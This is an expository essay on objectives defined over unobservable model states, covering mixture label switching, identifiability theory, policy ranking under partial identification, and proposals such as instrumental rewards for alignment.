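# Values Defined over Inferred World States When the States Are Not Identifiable

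## Valuing what can only be inferred

An objective is a function, such as a utility, reward or cost, that ranks policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Some objectives depend only on things an instrument can record, such as the temperature of a room. Others depend on things no instrument records, such as whether a creature is suffering. An observer sees movements, hears cries, perhaps measures a hormone, and infers whether the creature is suffering using a model of how suffering shows itself. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent state, which is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly and the model's user infers from observations.

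An objective over latent states gets its meaning from a model, which is a problem when several models fit the same data equally well but differ on what the hidden variables are. The instruction "keep the creature in state 1" can then mean different things in different models, and sometimes opposite things. Identifiability theory is about when data can resolve such differences. Economists have known of the problem since at least the 1930s, when they tried to recover supply and demand curves from market prices. Research on how it affects the goals of artificial agents is more recent.

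### Values as functions of latent variables

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values in general have this form. In his example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a distant country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about the same as a similar one without a genocide, even though they would much prefer the second. If a few pictures do show mass graves, probably through a news broadcast, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may learn only that the person prefers genocides to go unreported.

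The person's rankings are honest, but they reflect an estimate of the world, and the person cares about the world itself. To make this precise, Wentworth replaces the person with an idealized agent that has a causal model (a network of variables and the influences between them) and chooses actions to maximize expected utility. Most of the network's variables are latent, as are most of the utility function's inputs, so the agent may never learn how much utility it obtained. For example, someone can want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, act on that wish, and never find out whether the friend is happy.

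*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an essay on Wentworth's later work, describes even a particular ball on the floor as latent, because a toddler receives only light and touch, and the toddler's brain puts the ball together from these. In this sense, almost everything people care about is latent, and suffering is an especially hard case.

More evidence does not always help. Wentworth stresses that the kind of data matters as well as the amount, because values can depend on hidden differences between things that look the same, such as a happy smile and a rictus grin. A latent variable may also match nothing at all. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants real ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it isn't obvious which state of the world they want. He calls this question the pointers problem: which things in the world, or in another agent's model of it, if any,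 correspond to the latent variables in this agent's model, and what would it mean for them to correspond? The replies to Wentworth are mostly about how to carry values from one model to another, which becomes pressing when someone revises a model.

A smaller version of the problem arises with only one agent, one data set and one family of models. If the data don't determine which model in the family is right, and the models imply different latent states, the agent's utility function has no fixed referent. This version has the advantage of being mathematically tractable.

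### A creature with two hidden states

Suppose a creature is always in one of two hidden states, and a sensor gives a number each time someone checks on it. In one state the readings follow N(−2, 1), the normal distribution with mean −2 and variance 1, and in the other they follow N(2, 1). On any given check, the creature is in the low-reading state with probability 0.3 and the high-reading state with probability 0.7. An agent's utility is 1 when the creature is in "state 1" and 0 otherwise.

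This is a mixture model: each observation comes from one of K component distributions, here two, and the component is hidden. Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution. If state 1 is the low-reading state, the density of a reading x is

p(x) = 0.3 φ(x + 2) + 0.7 φ(x − 2).

Now exchange the two names, so that state 1 has mean 2 and probability 0.7, and state 2 has mean −2 and probability 0.3. The density becomes

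p(x) = 0.7 φ(x − 2) + 0.3 φ(x + 2),

which is the same sum in a different order. At x = −2, for instance, both versions give 0.1198.

The likelihood of a model is the probability, or probability density, that it gives to the collected data, considered as a function of the model's parameters. For independent readings, it is the product of p(x) over all of them. Every factor is the same in the two versions, so the product is too, however many readings there are. K components can be named in K! ways (120 for five components), and *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) notes that all of these namings also have the same posterior density in a Bayesian analysis that treats the components as exchangeable.

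After a reading of −2, Bayes' rule still gives "state 1" different probabilities in the two versions, 0.9992 in the first and 0.0008 in the second. Both versions describe the creature correctly, because "state 1" refers to a different condition in each. The utility function contains only the label, so it does not specify which condition is valued.

Statisticians regularly meet this problem and usually treat it as a bookkeeping nuisance. In *Recovering Posterior Beliefs in Credit Risk* (2026), a simulation study of lending, the component that the software labels 1 may correspond to the third true borrower profile. The study therefore tries every renumbering and keeps the one whose estimated means are closest to the true means. This works because the researcher specified the true profiles beforehand, but someone with a real creature and a real sensor has no known profiles to compare against.

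### What data can settle

Two models are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probability to every possible observation. For an agent that acts, the definition must also specify which observations are included. The models may be equivalent only for the data collected, or under every policy, in which case nothing the agent could do would distinguish them.

Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the meanings of identification in econometrics, gives the example of patients who either receive a treatment or do not. If the patients' prospects influence who gets treated, models with different average treatment effects can produce the same records. These models are equivalent only for the collected data, because assigning the treatment by coin flip would reveal the average effect. But if we swap the names of the creature's states throughout the model, so that whatever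 an action used to do to state 1 it now does to state 2, the original and swapped versions also predict the same results in every experiment, so they are equivalent under every policy.

A quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent models, so that unlimited data of the kind under consideration would determine it. The older textbook definition concerns the full list of a model's parameters. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) extends it to any quantity one might want to learn. This is the useful form for objectives, since the quantity of interest can be identifiable even when the model is not. In the running example, the probability of the low-reading state is identifiable because it is 0.3 under either naming. The probability of "state 1" is 0.3 under one naming and 0.7 under the other, so its identified set, Lewbel's term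 for the values that remain possible given everything the data could show, is {0.3, 0.7}.

Data often determine a model except for a known family of changes, in which case the model is identifiable up to a symmetry. For the creature, the symmetry is the exchange of two names. For models with continuous latent coordinates, it may be a rotation of the latent space, which changes no predictions if the rest of the model is adjusted to match. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, regard identifiability up to renaming as largely enough for practical use, at least when one fits by maximum likelihood. That is reasonable for their purposes, since a biologist who wants to know whether a sample contains two kinds of bacteria doesn't care which kind is listed first. But the standard can be too weak for someone writing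 an objective, because the value of a utility function that mentions "state 1" depends on which state has that name.

A model is generically identifiable if it is identifiable for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which a parameter drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting. If both of the creature's states produced readings from N(2, 1), any split between them would fit the data equally well. But the two means are exactly equal only on a set of measure zero in the family of two-component mixtures with unit variance, and the same is true of the cases where one of the states never occurs. For all other parameter values, the only ambiguity is which state gets which name. Allman and colleagues show that many widely used models with hidden classes are generically identifiable in this sense, up to renaming, although they fail the strict definition. They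 take this to explain why such models behave well in practice.

### Little data, failed fitting and non-identifiability

Someone who has fitted a model and is still unsure what its hidden states are may have any of three problems, and can easily spend money on the wrong fix.

The simplest cause of non-identifiability is too little data. After ten readings of the creature, an estimate of the 0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.14, which falls to about 0.014 after a thousand. Modellers of epidemics and other dynamical systems call a model practically non-identifiable when it would be identifiable from perfect data but the actual data are too few or too noisy. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) gives more data points or smaller measurement errors as the remedy.

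A fitting procedure may also stop at the wrong parameters. The usual method for mixtures, EM (expectation-maximization), alternates between computing how probable each latent state is for each observation under the current parameters and refitting the parameters using those probabilities as weights. These steps never lower the likelihood, but they can lead to a local maximum, where the likelihood is higher than at nearby points but may be far below the best value. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, proved that even with infinite data, the likelihood for some mixtures of three or more normal components, including equally weighted and well-separated ones, has local maxima arbitrarily worse than the best value. They also show that EM from a random start can end at a bad point with probability approaching 1 as the number of components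 grows. A better starting guess can help. According to *Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models* (2018), EM reaches the best solution if the components are far enough apart and the starting guess is close enough to their true centres.

Neither unlimited data nor perfect optimization removes non-identifiability. Koopmans (1949), who introduced the term "identifiability" in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, explains non-identifiability using a market. Each observation is a price and a quantity, the point where a demand line and a supply line cross, and both lines shift from period to period for unobserved reasons. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. He makes a false supply equation in a similar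 way, using different fractions. As long as the false demand and supply lines slope in the directions economists expect, no number of observations can reveal the deception, because any data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the false ones.

Information of another kind does help. Suppose rainfall shifts the supply of a crop and has no place in the demand equation. An equation that mixes some supply into demand would then contain rainfall, which distinguishes it from the true demand equation. Demand becomes identifiable, though supply does not. If rainfall doesn't actually affect supply, the gain disappears. In *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, Alsammani (2026) makes the same point about models built from differential equations. More data cannot resolve a structurally non-identifiable parameter while the measurement scheme stays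 fixed, and attaching a neural network to the model doesn't remove the problem either.

Non-identifiability can be hard to spot by inspection. Allman and colleagues recall an example from the statistician Leo Goodman, a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations per individual. The model has 14 parameters, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so one can vary the parameters continuously without changing any prediction. This is easy to miss because the space of all possible distributions of the observations has 15 dimensions, which seems enough to determine all 14 parameters.

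Non-identifiability can also matter less when more things are measured. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) study questionnaires with p yes-or-no items, where a few latent traits drive the answers and the distribution of those traits is unknown. Even if rotations are ignored, exact identifiability fails for almost every parameter value, however many people respond. But under some regularity conditions, the remaining ambiguity is at most of order exp{−c(log p)²} for some positive constant c, which shrinks faster than any power of 1/p as p grows.

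A simple way to separate some of these cases is to run the fitting procedure from many starting points and compare the likelihoods it reaches. If the likelihoods differ, at least one run has failed to find the maximum. If two runs reach the same likelihood with different parameters, that suggests non-identifiability. The two namings of the creature's states would produce such a tie. Allman and colleagues warn that the check relies on the number of equivalent solutions being finite. A tie on a small data set may also be a coincidence.

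Anyone who wants to attach values to latent states should therefore first test whether the objective ranks policies the same way under all the equivalent models. If it does not, they should find out which ambiguity the model has, which equivalent model the fitting procedure chose, and how useful human judgments can be, given that people are also inferring the state. They can then constrain the model and add anchors, which are observations whose latent state someone knows independently of the model. Finally, they need to keep the objective intact when the model changes.

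## Testing whether an objective is well defined

An objective over latent states is well defined if it ranks policies the same way in every observationally equivalent model. Anyone who can list those models can check this by computing the expected utility of each candidate policy in each model and comparing the rankings. The wording of the utility function must stay the same throughout, because the test is whether that wording is enough to determine the ranking.

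Economists run a similar check on public policies. Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, discusses Project STAR, an experiment that assigned pupils at random to small or large classes. Some pupils who had drawn a large class switched to a small one, so the data give only a range for the effect of a small class on each kind of pupil. Kasy places one policy above another only if it does better for every set of effects that the data and the assumptions leave open. Let h_a(X) and h_b(X) be the probabilities with which policies a and b put a pupil with characteristics X in a small class, and let g(X) be the average effect of a small class on such pupils. The policies' average scores differ by

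E[(h_a(X) − h_b(X)) g(X)],

and policy a ranks above policy b if this is positive for every g that remains possible.

Infinitely many g are possible, but it is enough to check the smallest and largest values of the difference. Suppose a small class changes scores by between 2 and 6 points for poor pupils and by between −1 and 3 points for better-off pupils, that the two groups are the same size, and that any combination of effects within these ranges is possible. Switching everyone from large to small classes changes the average by between 0.5 and 4.5 points, so small classes for everyone rank higher. Moving small classes from better-off pupils to poor ones changes the average by between −0.5 and 3.5 points, so the data don't determine how that policy ranks against the status quo.

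An objective can therefore leave some pairs of policies unranked and still rank the ones someone is choosing between. Whether it can rank them also depends on the assumptions and the goal. Kasy could not rank the alternatives in the STAR data by assuming only that the assignment was random. He could rank some of them after adding monotonicity assumptions, such as that a small class never lowers a pupil's score. Under those assumptions, moving teachers to poor pupils clearly helped if the goal was to raise the lowest scores, but had an ambiguous effect on the highest ones. Kasy also proves that if the effect is uncertain for every kind of pupil, and the policies must satisfy linear constraints such as a fixed budget, the data can rank all the policies only if they vary along a single dimension.

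### Policies that nobody has tried

The models in the STAR example are equivalent only for the collected data, and a trial in which every pupil stayed in the assigned class would rule many of them out. This situation is common because a model fitted to records has matched the world only under the policies people followed when the records were made, and the policies someone wants to rank are often new.

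*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem for world models, which are learned models that encode observations as latent states and predict how those states change. It assumes that the next latent state is Az + Ba plus noise, where z is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are fixed matrices. For a one-dimensional example, suppose a keeper always gives a dose equal to the state, so a = z. One model predicts an average next state of 0.5z + 0.3a. Another predicts 0.8z, so the dose has no effect. Both predict 0.8z whenever a = z, so no amount of such data can separate them. Now suppose the keeper wants the state close to zero, with a small penalty on dosing. Under the first model, it would be better to switch to a dose of −z, which would bring the average next state down to 0.2z. Under the second, it would be best to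 give no dose.

Slight variation in the doses makes the models distinguishable in principle, but the difference can be easy to miss. Suppose the first model is true, z has variance 1 before and after each step, and the dose equals z plus independent variation with variance 0.01. The mean squared prediction error is then 0.3591 for the true model and 0.3600 for the wrong one. But if the keeper stops dosing, the wrong model's average prediction is off by 0.3z. This gives a mean squared error of 0.09, a hundred times the gap between the two models' errors in the training data. Zhang and colleagues show that this amplification can grow in inverse proportion to the variation in the least varied direction of action, counting only the variation that remains once the state is known. If every direction has some such variation, and the true latent coordinates are sufficiently easier to predict than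 nonlinear functions of them, perfect training recovers both the states and the effects of actions, up to one shared rotation or reflection.

Success at a task is poor evidence that a model has learned faithful latent dynamics. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compared three latent world models on continuous-control tasks and found that high reward did not imply faithful dynamics, particularly when the models learned from pixels.

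The test is therefore worth running in two stages. The first covers all the models that are equivalent on the collected data. If the objective fails, the second covers only the models that are equivalent under every policy. If the objective then passes, new experiments can settle the ranking, at least in principle. If it fails again, the agent cannot settle the ranking through any actions and observations.

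### How the values can compare

Suppose two equivalent models assign expected utilities V₁(π) and V₂(π) to each policy π. In the simplest case, V₁(π) = V₂(π) for every policy. For the creature with two hidden states, one could assign utility 1 when two successive checks find it in the same state and 0 otherwise. If the checks are independent, the expected utility is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 however the states are named. Similarly, rotating the latent coordinates doesn't change the value of a rotation-invariant cost, as *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) points out.

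The values may also differ by a positive affine change, V₂(π) = cV₁(π) + d, with c > 0 and the same c and d for every policy. The ranking of policies then stays the same. This happens in inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers Boltzmann-rational agents, which take better actions more often but not always. Two reward functions give such an agent the same policy if and only if they differ by two kinds of change.

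One of these, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of these terms cancels except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the value of every policy that starts from s₀ shifts by the same amount. The other change, S′-redistribution, moves reward among the possible next states without changing the expected reward of each step, so policy values stay the same. Different reward functions can therefore define the same objective, which is why the test compares the values of policies. However, redistribution preserves these values only under the given transition probabilities, and they can change if the environment does.

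In the remaining case, the ranking changes. If the agent can also choose between policies by tossing a coin, there are no other cases, because two expected-utility functions that rank all such mixtures the same way must be positive affine transformations of each other. With only a few policies and no coin toss, two unrelated sets of values may produce the same ranking by chance, and they may disagree once another policy is added.

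### A treatment for the creature

Suppose a randomized trial shows that a treatment raises the share of the low-reading state from 0.3 to 0.6. The average reading falls from 0.8 to −0.4. Both ways of naming the states predict the same readings with and without treatment. The utility is still 1 in "state 1" and 0 otherwise.

| Meaning of "state 1" | Utility without treatment | Utility with treatment | Better policy |
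|---|---|---|---|
| Low-reading state | 0.3 | 0.6 | Treat |
| High-reading state | 0.7 | 0.4 | Don't treat |

A larger trial would measure these shares more precisely but wouldn't resolve the conflict. The conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers either. If the utility is u₁ in state 1 and u₂ in state 2, a policy's values under the two namings always add up to u₁ + u₂. A policy that does better than another under one naming must therefore do worse under the other, unless u₁ = u₂, in which case the objective doesn't distinguish the states. Averaging over the namings gives both policies 0.5, so it can't be used to choose between them.

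The objective "keep the creature in the state with the lower average reading" passes the test, because its value is 0.3 without treatment and 0.6 with it, however the states are labeled. Passing shows only that the wording picks out a definite state. Someone still has to decide whether it is the right one, since the low-reading state may be the one in which the creature suffers.

### Renaming the utility along with the states

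The reversal may seem artificial, because if state 1 becomes state 2, the utility function should change with it, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, make essentially this point about a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. Two models may store the blocks in opposite slots, but they can still give identical predictions and decisions if the same swap is applied to everything that refers to the slots, including which block each action moves. Kori and Russo therefore think exact recovery of a model is rarely the right goal. They ask for recovery up to changes that preserve the reasoning the model has to support.

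This works for the robot because the camera image identifies the red block by its colour, whatever its slot number. The utility function in Kori and Russo's definition can depend on the image as well as on the latent state, so whoever wrote "move the red block to the goal" can find the right slot in any version of the model.

Whether the creature's objective is well defined depends on how its utility came about. Suppose a designer fits the model on Monday, sees that state 1 has a mean reading of −2, and chooses that condition as the goal. On Tuesday the software refits the model and returns the states in the opposite order. The designer can compare the two fits and move the utility to state 2, because Monday's results show which condition they chose.

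Now suppose the designer wrote "utility 1 in state 1" before fitting any model. They can still match Tuesday's states to Monday's so that the utility stays with the same condition, but that condition is whichever one the software happened to label state 1 on Monday. Renaming the utility together with the states preserves what the utility refers to only if that was already settled. The objection is right only if something outside the model records which state the utility was attached to.

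### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

A more ambitious response is to define rewards without relying on the names of states. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2019) starts from agents that care about things they don't see, such as someone in Dominica who gives money to save people from malaria in Africa. A natural model is a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), in which the agent acts on hidden states that it sees only through noisy or incomplete observations. The reward depends on the hidden state, and the agent doesn't observe the reward either. Kosoy shows that such an agent may be unable to learn to act well, even if it knows the reward function and none of its actions are irreversible.

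The counterexample has two actions, a₋ and a₊, and three states: a starting state s₀ with reward ½, a state s₋ with reward 0, and a state s₊ with reward 1. Under one hypothesis, a₊ always leads to s₊ and a₋ always leads to s₋. Under the other, the effects of the actions are swapped. The best policy is always to take a₊ under the first hypothesis and always to take a₋ under the second. The agent receives the same observation on every round, so no experiment produces evidence about which hypothesis is true.

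If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the expected reward is ½ per round whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds up to 5, while an agent that knew the true hypothesis would get 9.5. Experience never narrows this gap. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's history leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, but it only hides the problem. The informed agent's reward also becomes a constant ½, so the loss from ignorance seems to disappear.

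Kosoy attributes the problem to assigning different rewards to s₋ and s₊, which have no observable difference, and proposes attaching rewards to instrumental states instead. An instrumental state consists entirely of predictions. With one step to go, it gives a probability distribution over observations for each action. With more steps to go, it also gives the instrumental state for the remaining steps after each possible action and observation. With no limit on the number of steps, it fully describes how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. Two instrumental states that predict the same histories under every policy are identical.

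Every hidden state in any POMDP with the same actions and observations corresponds to one instrumental state, so a reward defined on instrumental states automatically applies to all such models. In the counterexample, s₋ and s₊ correspond to a single instrumental state and must have the same reward. The creature fares better. Its two conditions lead to different readings, so they are different instrumental states, and a reward for the one with readings around −2 has the same value under both namings. (Kosoy's observations come from a finite set, so one would have to round the readings.)

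Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous and affine. Continuity means that two instrumental states must have nearly equal rewards if their predictions agree for long enough. An affine reward gives a probabilistic mixture of instrumental states the corresponding average of their rewards. For example, suppose a box has two buttons and a light, and the agent can press one button once. An instrumental state is a pair (x, y), where x is the chance of light after pressing the first button and y is the chance after pressing the second. A fair lottery between (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives an even chance of light whichever button the agent presses, and so does a fair lottery between (0, 1) and (1, 0). A single press can't distinguish the lotteries, so they are the same instrumental state, (1/2, 1/2). If the first two states had reward 1 and the last two had reward 0, the lotteries would have different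 expected rewards, 1 and 0, which is impossible if the reward is affine.

Kosoy's main theorem connects such rewards to experiments. An experiment here is a policy that stops with probability 1 in every environment, together with a bounded score for each history it might produce. Its expected score is always a continuous affine function of the instrumental state in which it began. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. For the box, if the reward is (x + y)/2, the agent can press a button at random and score 1 if the light comes on.

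By the theorem, the estimate is right on average, but a single run may be far off. The experiment may also ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximizer outside a closed box, using levers to shape the scrap metal inside. Opening a shutter briefly reveals the metal, but it also makes the machinery move chaotically, which destroys the shape. The maximizer can open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements make paperclips, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

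For learning, the experiments must also finish within a bounded expected time. Kosoy proves a guarantee for a simpler setting in which the agent observes the states but doesn't know what they mean in practice, such as a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. If no mistake is irreversible, the agent's average loss compared with an informed agent tends to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

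For finite POMDPs, a computer can check a related condition. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) study models that replace hidden states with the probabilities of tests, where a test is a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow. Each test has a list of success probabilities, one for each hidden state. Such a model can reproduce the original reward as a linear function of its test probabilities if and only if, for each action, the list of rewards across the hidden states is a linear combination of the tests' lists. Of the 63 POMDPs they examined, mostly standard examples from the literature, 8 fail the condition.

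In one of the failures, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells and earns a reward for loading at one end when empty and for unloading at the other when loaded. It observes only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. The POMDP has ten states, but the tests can't distinguish loaded from empty, and the best linear approximation of the reward gives 0.5 to both. The best policy for the true reward shuttles between the ends, whereas the best policy for the approximation goes to one end and stays there. In simulations, that policy earned 0.6 on the true task, compared with 4.5 for shuttling and 1.2 for moving at random.

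The corridor objective also fails the invariance test. A model in which the robot never picks anything up gives the same observations as the true model under every policy. In that model the robot is always empty, so it can collect the loading reward repeatedly without leaving the loading end. Baisero and Amato include the expected rewards in the model along with the test probabilities, which restores the right policy in every case they could solve. They can do this because they already know the true POMDP, including how loading works.

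### Valuing what nobody can check

Kosoy's definition excludes some things that people seem to care about. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a worker removes the plaque at the last minute, you may never find out, but you still care whether your name is on board. Once the craft is out of reach, nothing you can do will lead to different observations with the plaque aboard than without it. The two cases are the same instrumental state, so an instrumental reward cannot favour one over the other.

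Expected utility theory has no such restriction. A customer who thinks the name will be on board with probability 0.95 if they hire a careful engraver and 0.6 if they hire a careless one has a good reason to hire the careful one. Kosoy accepts that rewards can be unobservable if one gives up on learnability. The agent then does whatever is best according to its prior, the probabilities it initially gives to different hypotheses, and has no guarantee of doing well in the actual world.

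The plaque objective also fails the invariance test, since a world with the name on board and a world without it can give the customer identical observations. But "My name is on the plaque" has a definite meaning, and a technician who inspected the craft just before launch could say whether it was true. The customer lacks only the evidence, so the objective is unlearnable in Kosoy's sense. The creature objective fails because it is undefined. If nobody ever decided what "state 1" meant, no inspection of the creature could establish whether it means the low-reading condition.

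The mathematics alone doesn't show whether two hypotheses make different claims about the world. Kosoy's counterexample fits the plaque if s₊ is a world with the name on board and s₋ a world without it. The hypotheses then make different claims, and a customer who gives the first a probability of 0.9 should take a₊. But s₊ and s₋ could also be labels that nobody has tied to anything. The hypotheses would then describe the same world, and a probability of 0.9 for one of them would not be a belief about anything.

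An undefined objective can sometimes become merely uncertain. Suppose the designer of the creature's utility function replaces "state 1" with "not suffering", and assigns probability q to the low-reading condition being the one without suffering. Treatment then has an expected utility of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), and no treatment has 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), so treating is better if q is above one half. Knowledge of how related animals behave when injured could reasonably change q. But if the readings are the only evidence, q may never change, and two people who start with q on opposite sides of one half will keep disagreeing about the treatment.

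Kosoy's hardest case is the death of the agent. A bodyguard robot may have good reason to block a bullet with its body if this gives its client time to escape. But the robot observes nothing after it is destroyed. Representing this as a special observation that repeats forever makes every possible future after the robot's death the same instrumental state, with the same reward. The robot then cannot prefer a sacrifice that saves the client to one that achieves nothing.

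One way around this is to treat the destroyed robot as a ghost that still receives observations but whose actions have no effect. This would allow different rewards after death, but Kosoy considered it very fragile. Another is to allow arbitrary rewards for the states after death and rely on the prior, as with the plaque. Kosoy's most developed suggestion adds an external advisor who can steer the agent away from irreversible mistakes. Rewards would have to be instrumental while the agent is alive but could be anything after its death. Kosoy thought a learning guarantee was plausible in this setting but left the proof to future work.

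## When hidden categories can be renamed

With enough separate sensors, data can determine everything about a set of hidden categories except which name belongs to which category. One sensor was enough for the creature with two hidden states because the model assumed that the readings in each state follow a normal distribution with variance 1. A sensor that either sounds an alarm or stays silent provides much less information.

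### How many sensors are enough

A latent class model assumes that each case belongs to one of r hidden classes and that the sensors' readings are independent given the class. With two classes and p binary sensors, the model has 2p + 1 unknowns, which are the share of cases in one class and each sensor's alarm rate in each class. The readings can form 2^p patterns whose probabilities sum to 1, which gives 2^p − 1 equations. One sensor therefore gives one equation for three unknowns, two sensors give three equations for five unknowns, and three sensors give seven equations for seven unknowns.

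Suppose the creature's only sensor sounds on 40% of checks, and the checks are independent. To leave names aside for now, let the utility be 1 when the creature is in the state where the alarm sounds more often (the high-alarm state) and 0 otherwise. If this state has share π, and the alarm rate is a in it and b in the other state, the data fix only

πa + (1 − π)b = 0.4.

Any share π strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with this. For example, π could be 0.01, with a = 1 and b ≈ 0.394, or 0.99, with a ≈ 0.404 and b = 0. The expected utility equals π, so it can also be any value strictly between 0 and 1.

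The ranking of policies can still be definite. Suppose a treatment raises the alarm rate to 60% and affects only how often the creature is in each state. The share then rises by 0.2/(a − b), which is between 0.2 and 1, so treating is better in every equivalent model. But if treatment also subtracts 0.5 from utility, the ranking depends on a − b, which can't be determined from the sensor data. If treatment might also change how the creature behaves in each state, the ranking is undetermined even without that subtraction. For example, the share could have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 while the alarm rates in the two states rose from 0.7 to 1 and from 0.1 to 0.33.

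A second sensor doesn't settle the share either. Here are three models in which all the sensors have the same alarm rates.

| Share of high-alarm state | Alarm rate in that state | Alarm rate in the other state | Chance that two given sensors both sound | Chance that three sensors all sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.185 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.173 |

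Each sensor sounds half the time in every row, so with two sensors the models are equivalent for the collected data, even though expected utility ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. A third sensor separates them, but the differences are so small that an observer would need a few hundred checks to tell neighbouring rows apart.

A Bayesian analysis of two sensors still produces an answer, but the prior determines much of it. In *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions*, Lee, Marin and colleagues (2018) computed the exact posterior for the share of one of two classes from 50 people's answers to two yes-or-no items on a sociological questionnaire. A uniform prior gave a symmetric posterior with three peaks, and priors that favoured small shares greatly changed its range.

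For more classes, Allman and colleagues rely on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Take three sensors, and for each one write a matrix with a row for every class, listing the probabilities of the sensor's possible readings in that class. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If every class has a positive share and the three ranks satisfy

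I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the joint distribution of the readings determines all the shares and all the rates, up to renaming. For two classes the sum must reach 6, so every rank must be 2, which means that each sensor must respond differently to the two classes. A sensor with the same alarm rate in both has rank 1 and contributes nothing.

If the sensors have k₁, k₂ and k₃ possible readings, their Kruskal ranks are as large as they can be for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. The model is therefore generically identifiable up to renaming if

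min(r, k₁) + min(r, k₂) + min(r, k₃) ≥ 2r + 2.

For three classes, the condition requires a sum of 8, but three binary sensors give only 6. Allman and colleagues reach 8 by combining sensors. They group four of five binary sensors into two pairs, and each pair acts as one sensor with four readings, so the sum becomes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary sensors are enough for r classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so sixteen classes need no more than nine. For three classes, the bound of five is the best possible, since Goodman's non-identifiable example has four sensors.

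This depends on the sensors being independent given the class. If passing lorries set off all three alarms, the classes that best explain the pattern may be "lorry passing" and "no lorry passing".

### Why a symmetric prior makes the agent indifferent

Even with plenty of good sensors, the K! ways of numbering K latent states remain, all with the same likelihood. For a Bayesian agent, this has a drastic consequence. Let θ be the model's parameters, x all the data, and z_i the latent state behind observation i. The agent's probability that observation i came from state k is an average over its posterior for θ:

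P(z_i = k | x) = ∫ P(z_i = k | x_i, θ) p(θ | x) dθ.

Suppose the prior is symmetric, meaning that it gives θ the same density however the states are numbered. The likelihood has the same symmetry, so the posterior does too. Swapping the numbers k and l throughout θ therefore leaves the posterior density unchanged, but the probability that belonged to state k now belongs to state l. The integrals for k and l must then be equal. This is true of every pair of states, and the K probabilities add up to 1, so each is exactly 1/K.

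The result holds for any data. After a million checks, the agent can be practically certain that readings of −2 and 2 come from different states, and still give each reading a probability of 1/2 of coming from "state 1". If the prior is also symmetric about what actions do to the states, then under every policy, each of the K states has probability 1/K at every future time. With a utility of u_k in state k, every policy has the same expected utility, (u₁ + … + u_K)/K, so the agent is indifferent between them and won't treat the creature if doing so carries any penalty.

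Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, show the effect in data from the 1890s on the ratio of forehead to body length in 1,000 crabs. The biologist who collected the data suspected that the crabs belonged to two subspecies. With a symmetric prior and both numberings equally represented, every crab has a probability close to 1/2 of belonging to group 1. Stephens (2000) warned in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* that the common practice of estimating the groups' parameters by their posterior means often gives nonsensical answers. For the creature, it would give both states a mean reading of about 0, which the creature rarely produces.

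Nobody has to use a symmetric prior. Grün and Malsiner-Walli (2022), in *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models*, consider it sensible when no clear prior information distinguishes the components. Someone who has such information should put it in the prior, as Jasra and colleagues recommend. But if the designer has only written "utility 1 in state 1", there is no such information, and the agent's indifference is the correct response to an incompletely defined objective.

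### When the fitted results hide the problem

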